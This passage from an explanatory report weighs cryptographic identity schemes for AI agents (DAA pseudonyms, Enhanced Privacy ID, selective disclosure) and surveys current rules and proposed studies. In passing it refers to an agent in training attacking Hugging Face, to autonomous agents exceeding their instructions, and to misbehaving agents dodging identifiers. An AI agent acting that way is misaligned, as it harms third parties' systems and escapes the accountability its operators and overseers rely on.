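The hotel can therefore block pseudonym 49 after a fake booking. If the issuer lets each chip join only once, a scammer who wants ten thousand identities at that hotel needs ten thousand chips. If someone extracts the secret f from a chip and publishes it, every service can compute the matching pseudonym and reject it.

DAA doesn't allow tracing across services. The airline can't find out that the hotel has blocked the same chip, so the scammer starts with a clean record at the airline. Nobody can identify the chip's owner, even with a court order. Hugging Face would have learned that its attacker had genuine hardware, but not that the attacker was OpenAI.

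The chip can also choose a random B each time, so that even a single hotel can't recognise it. But this removes the repeated identifier that could reveal that a key has leaked. Each false report made with a leaked key appears to come from a new machine, and verifiers can't reject the key until they learn f.

Intel later developed Enhanced Privacy ID, a relative of DAA that restores some shared enforcement. A service can put a signature from an abusive chip on a list, and other services can require each chip that connects to prove that it didn't make that signature. The abusive chip can't, so it loses access to every service that uses the list, although its owner stays anonymous. Each chip has to supply a proof for every entry, so long lists slow the check.

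### Revealing only part of a credential

*Selective disclosure* hides information in a credential rather than the device itself. Suppose the travel firm's agent has a credential with its operator's name, its model version and the amount it is insured for. The issuer adds a random string to each item, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. To show the hotel only the insurance, the agent reveals that item and its random string. The hotel hashes them together and checks that the result is in the signed list. The random strings stop the hotel from discovering the other items by hashing likely guesses.

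The list and its signature look the same each time, so the hotel and airline could still use them to link the agent's visits. To prevent this, the issuer could supply a batch of single-use credentials, or the agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, which Otsuka and colleagues mention for this purpose. The hotel would then know that the agent was insured but not whom to sue. An issuer that kept its records could tell the hotel, but someone could also use those records to trace all of the issuer's customers.

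| Method | Can the hotel recognise a returning agent? | Can the hotel and airline compare records? | Can anyone identify the device or operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public persistent identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the register |
| New keys from a privacy authority | Only if the agent reuses a key | Only with the authority's help | Yes, the authority |
| DAA with B from the service's name | Yes | No | No |
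| DAA with a random B | No | No | No |
| Reused credential, name withheld | Yes | Yes | Yes, the issuer |
| Single-use credentials, name withheld | No | Only with the issuer's help | Yes, if the issuer keeps records |

For most private users, a separate pseudonym for each service seems the best compromise. The hotel can block an abusive agent, and the clinic's records stay separate from the hotel's. Pseudonyms are a poor fit for a commercial operator whose agents can damage strangers' systems, because the victim needs to know who the operator is. A company has less reason than Priya to hide which agents it runs, and it can identify itself without revealing which customer an agent is serving.

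### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule about AI systems identifying themselves, but Article 50 mostly concerns disclosing the use of AI, not identifying a particular agent. Since August 2026 it has required developers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A notice on the screen can satisfy this duty, and it need not name the operator or include any proof. The duty doesn't apply when an agent deals only with other software, such as a hotel's booking system. Article 50 also provides for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

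Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main instruments in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore in April 2026 and described none that requires hardware-attested identity. China requires developers to register public AI services and to label generated content to identify the system that produced it. Singapore's cybersecurity agency goes further on agents by advising organisations to keep a register of trusted agents and to authenticate them with verifiable credentials that use short-lived tokens. The United States has no federal law on AI identity.

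This is good evidence that no general requirement exists in those five places, but a survey of the main instruments could miss a narrower duty in banking or defence rules. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* also suggests that there is no general requirement. It promotes hardware attestation and lists legal developments in support, yet it describes the AI Act's high-risk rules as technology-neutral. It also reports that Sweden's privacy regulator accepted TEEs in May 2026 as a way to meet the EU's data-security rules, which allows companies to use the technology but doesn't require them to.

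American agencies have so far offered advice. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity. It covers authentication, authorisation, proof of who did what, defences against hidden instructions, and governance, but Otsuka and colleagues found no guidance in it on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a separate initiative on agent standards the same month. In May the National Security Agency published a 17-page document on the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. According to the conference slides, the agency wants agents to prove their identity cryptographically and wants logs that others can check, but it doesn't ask for either to depend on a key stored in a chip.

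The IETF's RATS architecture defines a vocabulary for attestation but does not require anyone to use it. The AIMS draft, an individual submission to a working group on workload identity, would give an agent a credential that also identifies the person or organisation that owns it, information that Hugging Face lacked. Even a finished IETF standard would bind only those who chose to adopt it or whose customers required it.

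Otsuka and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable when an autonomous agent exceeds its instructions. A victim given a verified name would know whom to contact, but might not know whom a court would hold responsible. Australia could be an early test, as Information Age reports that the Medicare incident strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The delays in that incident suggest that a reporting deadline should come before an identity requirement.

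### What would settle the question

Two incidents at one company are a small sample, and agents in training aren't typical of those that customers use. For every serious incident, governments could require operators and victims to record when the agent acted, when someone noticed, when someone identified the operator and when the victim learned of it. If most of the delay fell between noticing the incident and identifying the operator, as it may have at Hugging Face, identifiers would be worth spending a lot on. If it fell elsewhere, as in the Medicare case, the money would be better spent on monitoring and enforcing deadlines.

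Developers could also measure how often a misbehaving agent keeps its identifier. They could run agents in a closed test network where the gateway attaches identifiers, leave open several routes that attach none, and count the share of unauthorised requests that still carry an identifier. A share near 100% would answer the objection that identifiers cover only obedient agents. A low share would mean that a requirement mostly burdens operators whose agents cause little trouble.

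A group of hotels and airlines could also test whether reducing privacy prevents fraud. They could accept a different pseudonym for each service from half of their customers' agents and a shared identifier from the rest, then compare fraud losses. If the losses were similar, there would be little reason to make private users' agents traceable across services. If the shared identifier prevented much more fraud, legislators would still have to decide how much surveillance of ordinary customers the saving could justify.
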